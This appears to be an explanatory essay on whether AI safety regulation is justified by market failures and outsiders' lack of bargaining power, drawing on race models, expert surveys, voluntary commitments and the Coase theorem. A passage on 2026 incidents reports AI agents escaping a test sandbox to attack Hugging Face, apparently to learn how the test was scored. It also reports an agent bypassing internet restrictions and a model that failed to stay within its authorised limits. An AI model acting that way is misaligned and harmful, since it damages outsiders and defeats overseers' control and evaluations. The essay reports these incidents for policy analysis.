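# Mandatory AI safety rules and people who cannot bargain: do weak bargaining power and market failure justify regulation?

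## What is the argument for mandatory rules, and whom would they protect?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) create risks for people they never deal with, and lawmakers disagree about whether to respond with legally binding safety rules. The case for such rules combines two ideas. The first is that many of the people at risk lack bargaining power, which is the ability to get better terms by refusing, going elsewhere or demanding payment. The second is that markets put no price on certain large and uncertain harms.

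Suppose an employer screens job applications with an AI system, built on a model that another company trained, and the system marks down people of one applicant's background. The employer rejects her. She did not choose the model, has no contract with its developer, and may not know that software sorted the applications. She was never the developer's customer, so she cannot threaten to take her business elsewhere. An expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) described this kind of applicant and thought the survey should have had a separate category for people affected by AI systems that others use. This applicant is hypothetical, and a lost job is a small harm compared with the ones that most worry AI researchers, but the patients of a hospital that criminals shut down with AI-written malware would have just as little to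 bargain with.

### Rules, promises and lawsuits

A mandatory safety rule is a legal duty to take specified precautions before harm occurs, with penalties for breach. Drug approval in the United States works this way. The manufacturer must submit clinical test results to the Food and Drug Administration, whose scientists decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks (Brookings, *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?*). Other mandatory rules require much less. Some US states require an agent selling a house to disclose any defects they know about. A rule may also set a goal and let the firm decide how to meet it.

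A voluntary commitment is a precaution that a company promises to take but can drop without legal penalty. Saeri and colleagues warn that self-regulation may fail, and cite a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

Liability, by contrast, obliges whoever caused a harm to pay for it afterwards. The prospect of paying may well make a company careful in advance, but no court looks at its precautions until a victim sues. Brookings uses "regulation" broadly enough to include court rulings that set new precedents. The narrower sense, which excludes such rulings, is more useful here because one of the points in dispute is whether lawsuits could replace rules.

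### How markets fail, and where bargaining power comes in

A market failure occurs when voluntary trade leaves people worse off than another feasible arrangement would. Falling short of an ideal that no government could reach does not count as a market failure. Three forms of market failure are relevant to AI.

An external cost, or negative externality, is harm that neither the producer nor the buyer of a product pays for. *Why Regulate?*, a chapter in Baldwin, Cave and Lodge's textbook on regulation (2011), gives the example of a tyre manufacturer that dumps its waste in a river. The price of the tyres doesn't include the cost of cleaning the river, so customers buy too many tyres and the manufacturer spends too little on cleaner methods. Similarly, if a developer releases a model that helps criminals write malware, the subscription price doesn't include the victims' losses.

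Public goods are benefits that reach people whether or not they pay, because excluding non-payers would cost too much. National defence is the usual example. Each person has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay for it. Protection against an epidemic that someone designed with the help of AI would also be a public good. A customer who paid extra for a model with better safeguards would be protecting millions of strangers and would receive only a tiny share of the protection herself. Most customers would therefore decline to pay, even if the safeguards were worth more to everyone together than they cost.

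The third form is unequal information, where the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. A buyer who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one has no reason to pay more for the safe one. A firm's concern for its reputation helps, though Brookings doubts that it is enough where harm arrives late or is hard to trace. There may also be too little information to begin with. Testing costs money, and Baldwin and colleagues point out that a firm's rivals can use the results without paying for them. They add that firms in an industry may all keep quiet about a hazard their products share. Before the US government required disclosure, most American buyers could not get accurate figures for the nicotine in cigarettes.

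Weak bargaining power differs from these three things, although it often accompanies them. Baldwin and colleagues list it separately in a table of thirteen reasons to regulate. They treat equal bargaining power as a precondition for an efficient or fair allocation of resources. In their labour market example, nobody can assume that workers will negotiate decent health and safety protection when unemployment is high. The table has separate entries for external costs, such as a polluted river, and for the interests of future generations, which it calls "planning". A single law can rest on several of these reasons. For health and safety law, they name external costs, poor information, unequal bargaining, human rights and paternalism, citing Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982).

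Brookings lists four market failures: excess market power, external costs, unequal information and the overuse of shared resources such as fisheries. Unlike Baldwin and colleagues, it treats unequal bargaining power only as one of several obstacles that keep people from settling an external cost by private negotiation. The two accounts differ on a worker or customer who accepts a bad contract that harms nobody else. For Baldwin and colleagues, her weak position can be a reason for a rule by itself, while on the Brookings account it seems to count only if one of the four failures is also present.

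The label also affects the choice of remedy. Breyer's central claim in *Regulation and Its Reform*, according to the bookseller Abbey's description, is that the type of regulation must match the market defect it is meant to correct. He criticises US controls on prices and entry in trucking, a competitive industry, because such controls suit natural monopolies such as electricity supply. A similar mismatch could occur with AI if a law guaranteed customers better contract terms. It might make up for their weak bargaining position but do nothing for the rejected job applicant, who signed no contract with the developer.

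### Three groups of people at risk

One group that a rule might protect is the contracting parties, who deal with the developer directly: its customers, its employees, and firms that build products on its model. They can bargain, but many have little bargaining power, and how much they have depends on their alternatives. A large bank that can choose among several developers may get much of what it asks for, while a freelance translator will probably accept the standard terms.

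Outsiders are living people or organisations exposed to the risk without any dealings with the developer. They do not bargain with the developer at all, so calling them weak bargainers would be misleading. To bargain, they would have to learn that the risk exists, find one another, agree on a demand and pay someone to press it. Economists call the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement "transaction costs". For millions of scattered people, these costs can easily exceed what any one of them stands to gain.

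Future people may be affected by what is done now, but they do not exist yet. Unlike outsiders, who could in principle organise if it became easy enough, they cannot organise at all.

The same person can belong to more than one group. An engineer at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) bargains over her salary and perhaps her working conditions. But her contract may give her no more say than her neighbours have over the risk that somebody will use the company's model to attack the power grid.

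### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument for mandatory rules runs as follows.

1. AI developers impose a risk of serious harm on other people.
2. Those people cannot protect themselves by bargaining.
3. No milder remedy, such as liability, insurance, taxes or voluntary commitments, would protect them well enough.
4. A feasible rule would do more good than harm.

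If all four premises hold, lawmakers have good reason to impose the rule. But each can fail, and the discussion below tests them in turn.

The first premise fails if the risk is slight, or if developers already have enough to lose that they take proper care without being forced to. The second is weakest for contracting parties with good alternatives. For outsiders, it depends on how high transaction costs are, because the Coase theorem implies that people could settle external costs among themselves if transaction costs were low and legal rights were clear. For future people, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is harder to establish because it requires showing that decisions taken now will harm them. The third premise requires comparing mandatory rules with each milder remedy, both alone and in combination.

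The fourth premise is the easiest to take for granted. Baldwin and colleagues insist that the flawed market should be compared with regulation that has flaws of its own, and regulation has produced both successes and expensive mistakes. In 1990 the US Congress capped the power-plant emissions that cause acid rain and let the plants trade allowances under the cap. Brookings credits the programme with preventing between 20,000 and 50,000 deaths a year, and reports estimates that put its benefits at about 40 times its costs. The permit rules for clean-energy projects have worked less well. Congress and the agencies meant them to protect local communities and the environment, but federal environmental reviews now take a median of 3.5 years, and Brookings judges that the cost of the delays far exceeds the harm the projects would do to their neighbours. In both cases the government was responding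 to a real external cost, so finding a market failure does not show that the rule written to correct it will be a good one.

### What 272 experts judged

The survey by Saeri and colleagues offers evidence on the first two premises. It was a Delphi study, which questions experts anonymously over several rounds. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries with experience of work on AI risk. In September 2025 the experts first rated 24 risks, each rating only those in their own field. In October they saw the whole panel's ratings and written reasons, with the names removed, and could revise their own ratings. They did this again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

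The panel rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and responsibility. Vulnerability meant how exposed an actor was and how badly the harm would hurt it. Responsibility combined an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing it. For nearly all the risks, the median vulnerability score was 4 or 5 for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", the people whom AI decisions affect indirectly, such as the job applicant. Developers of general-purpose models typically scored 3 or 4. For responsibility, those developers scored 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most of them, while affected stakeholders mostly scored 2 or 3. One expert wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk", which is close to the second premise.

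The survey's AI users are roughly the contracting parties, and its affected stakeholders are roughly the outsiders. The survey had no category for future people, and its questions covered only the next five years.

Industries besides AI also have a gap between those who bear a risk and those who can reduce it. Saeri and colleagues give the example of airline passengers, who depend on engineers and regulators. In aviation, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability bridge the gap, but the researchers consider the equivalents for AI to be new or missing. Not every panellist wanted developers to carry the main burden. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, manufacturers would make blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs. The comparison has some force for ordinary misuse of a general-purpose tool, but less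 where a single act of misuse could kill a great many people, because punishing the user afterwards would not save them.

For each risk, the panel's experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible disaster on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies add no new AI-specific precautions, the average expert put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

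These figures are averages of personal judgments, not measured frequencies. The panel also probably leans towards worry. Some members put themselves forward through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction) do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of 800 million deaths.

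The threshold for catastrophe is also broad enough to include both a loss of $100 billion and the death of a million people, and the researchers concede that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered. The difference matters greatly for the choice between rules and lawsuits, because money can in principle make up for a financial loss but cannot bring back the dead. Adding the 18 probabilities together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the survey did not ask about them jointly.

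The second scenario covered any action companies and governments might take, voluntary or compulsory, so the fall from 21% to 12% cannot be credited to regulation alone. Its description was also so short that the experts may have pictured quite different policies. The survey did not ask them which precautions would work or what they would cost.

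## Would AI developers take enough care without binding rules?

A developer might take proper care without a law because an accident would seriously harm it too. Whether it does depends on how much of the harm the developer itself would bear.

Suppose a safety measure costs $400 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. On average it prevents $1 billion of harm, so it benefits society more than it costs. But suppose the developer would bear only 5% of the harm, through lost sales and damage to its own property, and strangers would bear the rest. The accident would then cost the developer $5 billion, and the measure would save it only $50 million on average. A developer that considers only its own finances would not pay for the measure unless it bore at least 40% of the harm.

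The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any level of care, meaning the money a developer spends or the delay it accepts to make harm less likely. Society does best if the developer keeps adding precautions until the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm. A developer that bears 5% of the harm stops much earlier, when the last dollar prevents $20 of expected harm, because it saves only $1 of that itself.

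However, the developer would have bought the same measure if it had cost $30 million. External costs therefore lead us to expect too little care rather than none. AI companies employ safety teams and test their models, but this doesn't refute the argument, which is about the precautions they leave out.

### What developers themselves stand to lose

One objection is that 5% is far too low. A catastrophe could bankrupt the company that caused it and kill the people who run it, and even a modest accident could ruin the company's reputation.

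However, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an accident killed a million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion. A developer worth $500 billion that was wiped out by the accident would bear 5% of that harm, and an even smaller share in a larger catastrophe.

The lives of executives and engineers are harder to include in this calculation. People fear their own deaths, and many who work in AI also care about strangers. A company run by such people may well spend more on safety than is financially justified. But an executive who weighs her own death against the company's prospects still leaves out nearly everyone else who would die. And slowing down protects her only if it makes the catastrophe less likely, which it may not do if a rival would build the same system a few months later.

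*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes this point. If a catastrophe would hit every competitor no matter who caused it, each competitor faces that loss whether it goes first or second. The loss cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the prize for winning. It cancels completely only if the danger is the same whoever wins. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has, if anything, an extra reason to hurry.

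Companies may also be wrong about how careful they are. In the example above, a developer that trusts its existing safeguards might think the extra measure would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and so value it at $10 million instead of $50 million. Even if companies' estimates are right on average, honest errors can lead to too little care. If five companies judge the same next step and four decide it is too dangerous, the fifth goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

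Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary enough to leave plenty of room for such disagreement. Those collected by Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* range from medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers to 75% for rapid development with almost no safety effort. The people who made these estimates were, however, answering somewhat different questions.

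Reputation gives a company a reason to prevent smaller accidents too, but its rivals share much of the damage when one happens. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the damage from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry, not just the firm at fault. The chemical industry learned this after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that, in industry polls, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except for people living within a few miles of a plant. A careful company therefore pays for its precautions alone, while careless competitors can free ride on the reputation those precautions earn.

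### How a race lowers safety

A developer that pauses for tests may also lose its lead to a competitor, a risk the $400 million example left out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum of µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

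A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Precautions can set a team back by at most one point, so skill decides most races if µ, the ceiling on skill, is high. If µ is low, a team can win by skimping on precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams face the same choice, so they choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

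- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than watching a rival win, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s and the team would then have lost e. The gain is therefore εse/µ.
- The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

Each team lowers its safety level, s, until lowering it further would bring no net gain. That point is s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

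In this model, the disaster harms only the teams themselves. They regard it as the worst possible outcome, yet they still give up half or more of their safety. Competition can therefore undermine care even when no harm falls on outsiders. This is a stronger answer to the objection that developers have their own stake in avoiding disaster than the point that they bear only a small share of the harm. Real developers have both reasons to take too little care.

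Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

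In the table, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is the middle row at µ = 5, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams cut corners there, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. Knowing about rivals can also increase the danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that knows nothing about its rivals.

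In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of "doom" if AGI arrives goes up.

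Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for each, and extra resources can make the outcome safer. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value turns negative, and extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Firms keep racing even then. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

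Neither model includes customers who choose products for their safety. If buyers could recognise a safe AI system and would pay more for it, competition might improve safety, as it has to some extent with cars. But that would mostly protect the buyers, because safeguards that protect strangers are a public good.

### Could developers slow down together?

If racing harms AI developers, they have a reason to agree to slow down. Gan's model compares such an agreement with one company slowing down alone. In the model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy all three businesses. Each developer considers the danger to its own business but ignores the danger it creates for the other two.

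When the three companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to just 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

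Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the three companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The rule nearly stops capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. A rule that may delay progress by at most 12 months lowers the chance from 75% only to 47%. The model counts only the developers' interests, so it leaves out the deaths of outsiders and whatever the public would lose by waiting longer for better AI.

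A promise to keep to the slower pace would not hold in the model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. In their model, when a company credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. But it is hard to make a promise credible if the company can withdraw it whenever it likes.

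For AI developers, being able to see what rivals do may matter as much as binding rules. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop development permanently. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profits, each would stop if the other did. If both can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, they may race until disaster, because a firm that stops gets no quick response from its rival. The same thing happens if each firm doubts that the other would ever stop.

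At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, two AI chief executives described this problem. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men. Judging by their model, fast, trustworthy monitoring could partly replace a rule, but not entirely, because the two firms stop where it suits them and ignore outsiders' losses.

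There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

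Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players who faced 60%, although the researchers had predicted that players with more to lose would be more careful. Players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. In later analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind seemed to have the same effect.

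Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation. The participants were also not running companies, and their unsafe choices endangered only themselves. Still, the result offers little support for expecting developers to be careful out of fear for their own future.

### What companies did with earlier promises

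In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models from theft and publish safety reports. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of 16 signatories had kept its promises by the end of 2024.

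The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the low scorers barely develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company might have taken the same precautions anyway. Wang and colleagues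 do establish that outsiders often had no way to check whether companies kept their promises. The government had not set up a system to monitor the promises or report on them.

The chemical industry has a longer and better-measured record. In October 1989, with public opinion turning against the industry, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 recommended management practices. Every member had to join. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

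In a 2000 study in the *Academy of Management Journal*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that US law required factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

Firms with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members did not improve faster than non-members. In some of the calculations, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they advise caution about saying that the programme did harm.

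The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the pace of improvement rose after the programme began. But members improved no faster than they had before joining. The faster improvement came from non-members, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to them. The study covers only emissions, so it could have missed progress in other areas, such as accident prevention.

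King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier researcher had judged very successful. The institute could pass its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Self-regulation seems to have worked there because a government agency could act on the institute's findings.

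The chemical industry eventually moved in the same direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the study had helped to bring about reform. He said effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, and often have third parties check compliance.

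AI companies have been much freer to change their own terms. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its flagship pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The race models predict this kind of retreat, in which a company drops a promise when keeping it might mean losing its position. The decision can be defended, since a careful company that falls behind may leave the frontier to less careful ones, but the people whom the old pledge protected had no say in the change.

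### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a safety test of the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The test environment should have been isolated, but between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers and had taken no part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them.

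Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August. Whatever other business the two companies had, Hugging Face had no reason to know about the test, so it could hardly have bargained for a more secure test environment. Part of the harm from weak isolation fell on an outsider, as in the $400 million example, though on a far smaller scale.

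The best evidence for the other side is what the companies did next. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra*, published the next month, explained that OpenAI had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

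In September an OpenAI agent got around the internet restrictions on a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

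No law forced the companies to do any of this, and it must have cost them money and taken time. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, though easier to reconcile with the more modest claim that developers take too little care. Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. By then, the developer's own share of the expected harm had probably grown, because another break-in would have brought lawsuits, angry customers and political trouble. Several of the pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

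The companies were also acting under government scrutiny. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into AI companies, according to the September Axios report *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, and a US senator was investigating the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI's September pause. The threat of regulation, which King thought voluntary programmes need, may therefore have contributed to the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down within weeks of each other, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when they can see each other stop, though each had its own incidents to respond to.

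On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. A company can admit evaluators on its own without falling far behind. In the race models, however, a company that slows down alone loses too much ground, and Amodei asked for a joint effort to slow down.

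### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do, assign a team to make sure the controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

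The accord goes further than Responsible Care did in its first decade, because it includes an outside check. But it is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not require the companies to publish what the auditors find. The people at risk may therefore be no better able to verify these promises than those of 2023. The threat of regulation also looked weak that week, when the Associated Press published *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

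The accord also does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan argues that it will do little about the race. Better audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The drop would be larger if the companies did not use some of the added safety to race faster. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance is about 4%. These figures depend on the same illustrative assumptions as before, and the model cannot show whether the audits will be any good.

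If the companies agreed on a common speed limit, they could come into conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. A law firm that Gan cites says even the regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. The chemical association faced a similar obstacle, since antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its members. A government that wants companies to slow down together may have to permit the agreement or impose the limit itself.

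Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The accord says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Such a law would make the controls and audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

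## Could the people at risk bargain with developers themselves?

If AI developers take too little care, the people at risk might pay them to take more, or demand payment for accepting the danger. Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that private deals like these would handle external costs efficiently if bargaining cost nothing.

His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 a year. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to have the third steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. The third steer costs the rancher $3 a year under either law,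 so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law changes only who pays whom.

Coase thought economists should ask which harm is more serious, instead of asking how to stop one party from harming another. Protecting a farmer's crops from a rancher's cattle, for example, harms the rancher. Likewise, delaying a risky AI model protects outsiders, but it costs the developer money and keeps a useful product from its customers.

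Economists later named this argument the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes six decades of controversy over its meaning. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) gives a version with five conditions: property rights are perfect, contracts are perfectly enforceable, transaction costs are zero, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and all parties are rational. If all five hold, the outcome is efficient, meaning it produces the greatest total benefit measured in money, whoever holds the right at the start. Who holds it at the start affects only how the parties share the benefit.

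Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", and he went on to consider what happens when transaction costs are high.

### A deal with 300 million people

Suppose a project is worth $2 billion to a developer and imposes an expected harm of $10 on each of 300 million people. The total harm is $3 billion, so stopping the project would bring a net gain of $1 billion.

If bargaining were free, the project would stop no matter who had the right to decide. If the developer had the right to go ahead, the 300 million could pay it $8 each to stop. The developer would receive $2.4 billion for giving up a $2 billion project, and each person would avoid a $10 harm for $8. If the people had the right to refuse, the developer would have to offer them at least $3 billion, which is more than the project is worth. It would drop the project, and the people would keep their $2.4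 billion.

Suppose it costs $5 to find each person, explain the deal and collect the money. Reaching 300 million people would then cost $1.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to be gained. Contacting fewer people doesn't help, because each person would contribute at most $10, leaving $5 after those costs. Even the whole population could raise only $1.5 billion towards the $2 billion the developer would want.

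When bargaining costs this much, the project goes ahead if the developer holds the right and stops if the people at risk hold it. Coase reached the same general conclusion: when transactions are costly, who the law gives the right to at the start affects what happens as well as who pays. A legislature therefore can't stay neutral by leaving the matter to the parties, because letting the developer go ahead is a decision about who holds the right.

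The legislature must also choose how to protect the right. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways to do this. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree to the price. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage it without asking, but must pay an amount that a court or another official sets. For example, a homeowner can refuse any private buyer but must usually accept fair compensation if the government needs the land for a road. The third way is to make the right inalienable, which means the owner may not sell it at all.

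Either kind of protection would stop the $2 billion project, since the developer would owe $3 billion. The two rules differ if the project is worth $5 billion, and so does more good than harm. Under a property rule, each of the 300 million people has a veto, and anyone can hold out for a large share of the $2 billion surplus. A few thousand people demanding $1 million each would stop the project. A liability rule removes the veto, and the project goes ahead once the developer pays everyone $10. But this works only if a court can measure the harm and the developer can afford to pay for it.

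Coase considered another way to avoid bargaining: putting everything under one owner. Somebody who owned both the ranch and the farm would weigh cattle against crops without negotiating with anyone. Coase recognised that no company could do this for smoke that spreads over a whole city. An AI developer couldn't do it for everyone its models might harm, either.

Coase thought direct regulation was particularly likely to improve matters in cases like smoke pollution, where many people are involved. But he warned that governments make mistakes, face political pressure and have no competitors to keep them efficient, and that a general rule will fit some cases badly. Sometimes, he wrote, doing nothing is better than paying for any of the remedies. His argument against automatic regulation therefore leaves room for AI safety rules, provided someone has compared their costs with those of the alternatives.

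### Why cheaper communication would not be enough

Technology might cut the cost of reaching each person from $5 to one cent, so contacting all 300 million would cost only $3 million. But if the developer has the right to go ahead, somebody still has to raise $2 billion to stop it, and everyone can hope that others will pay.

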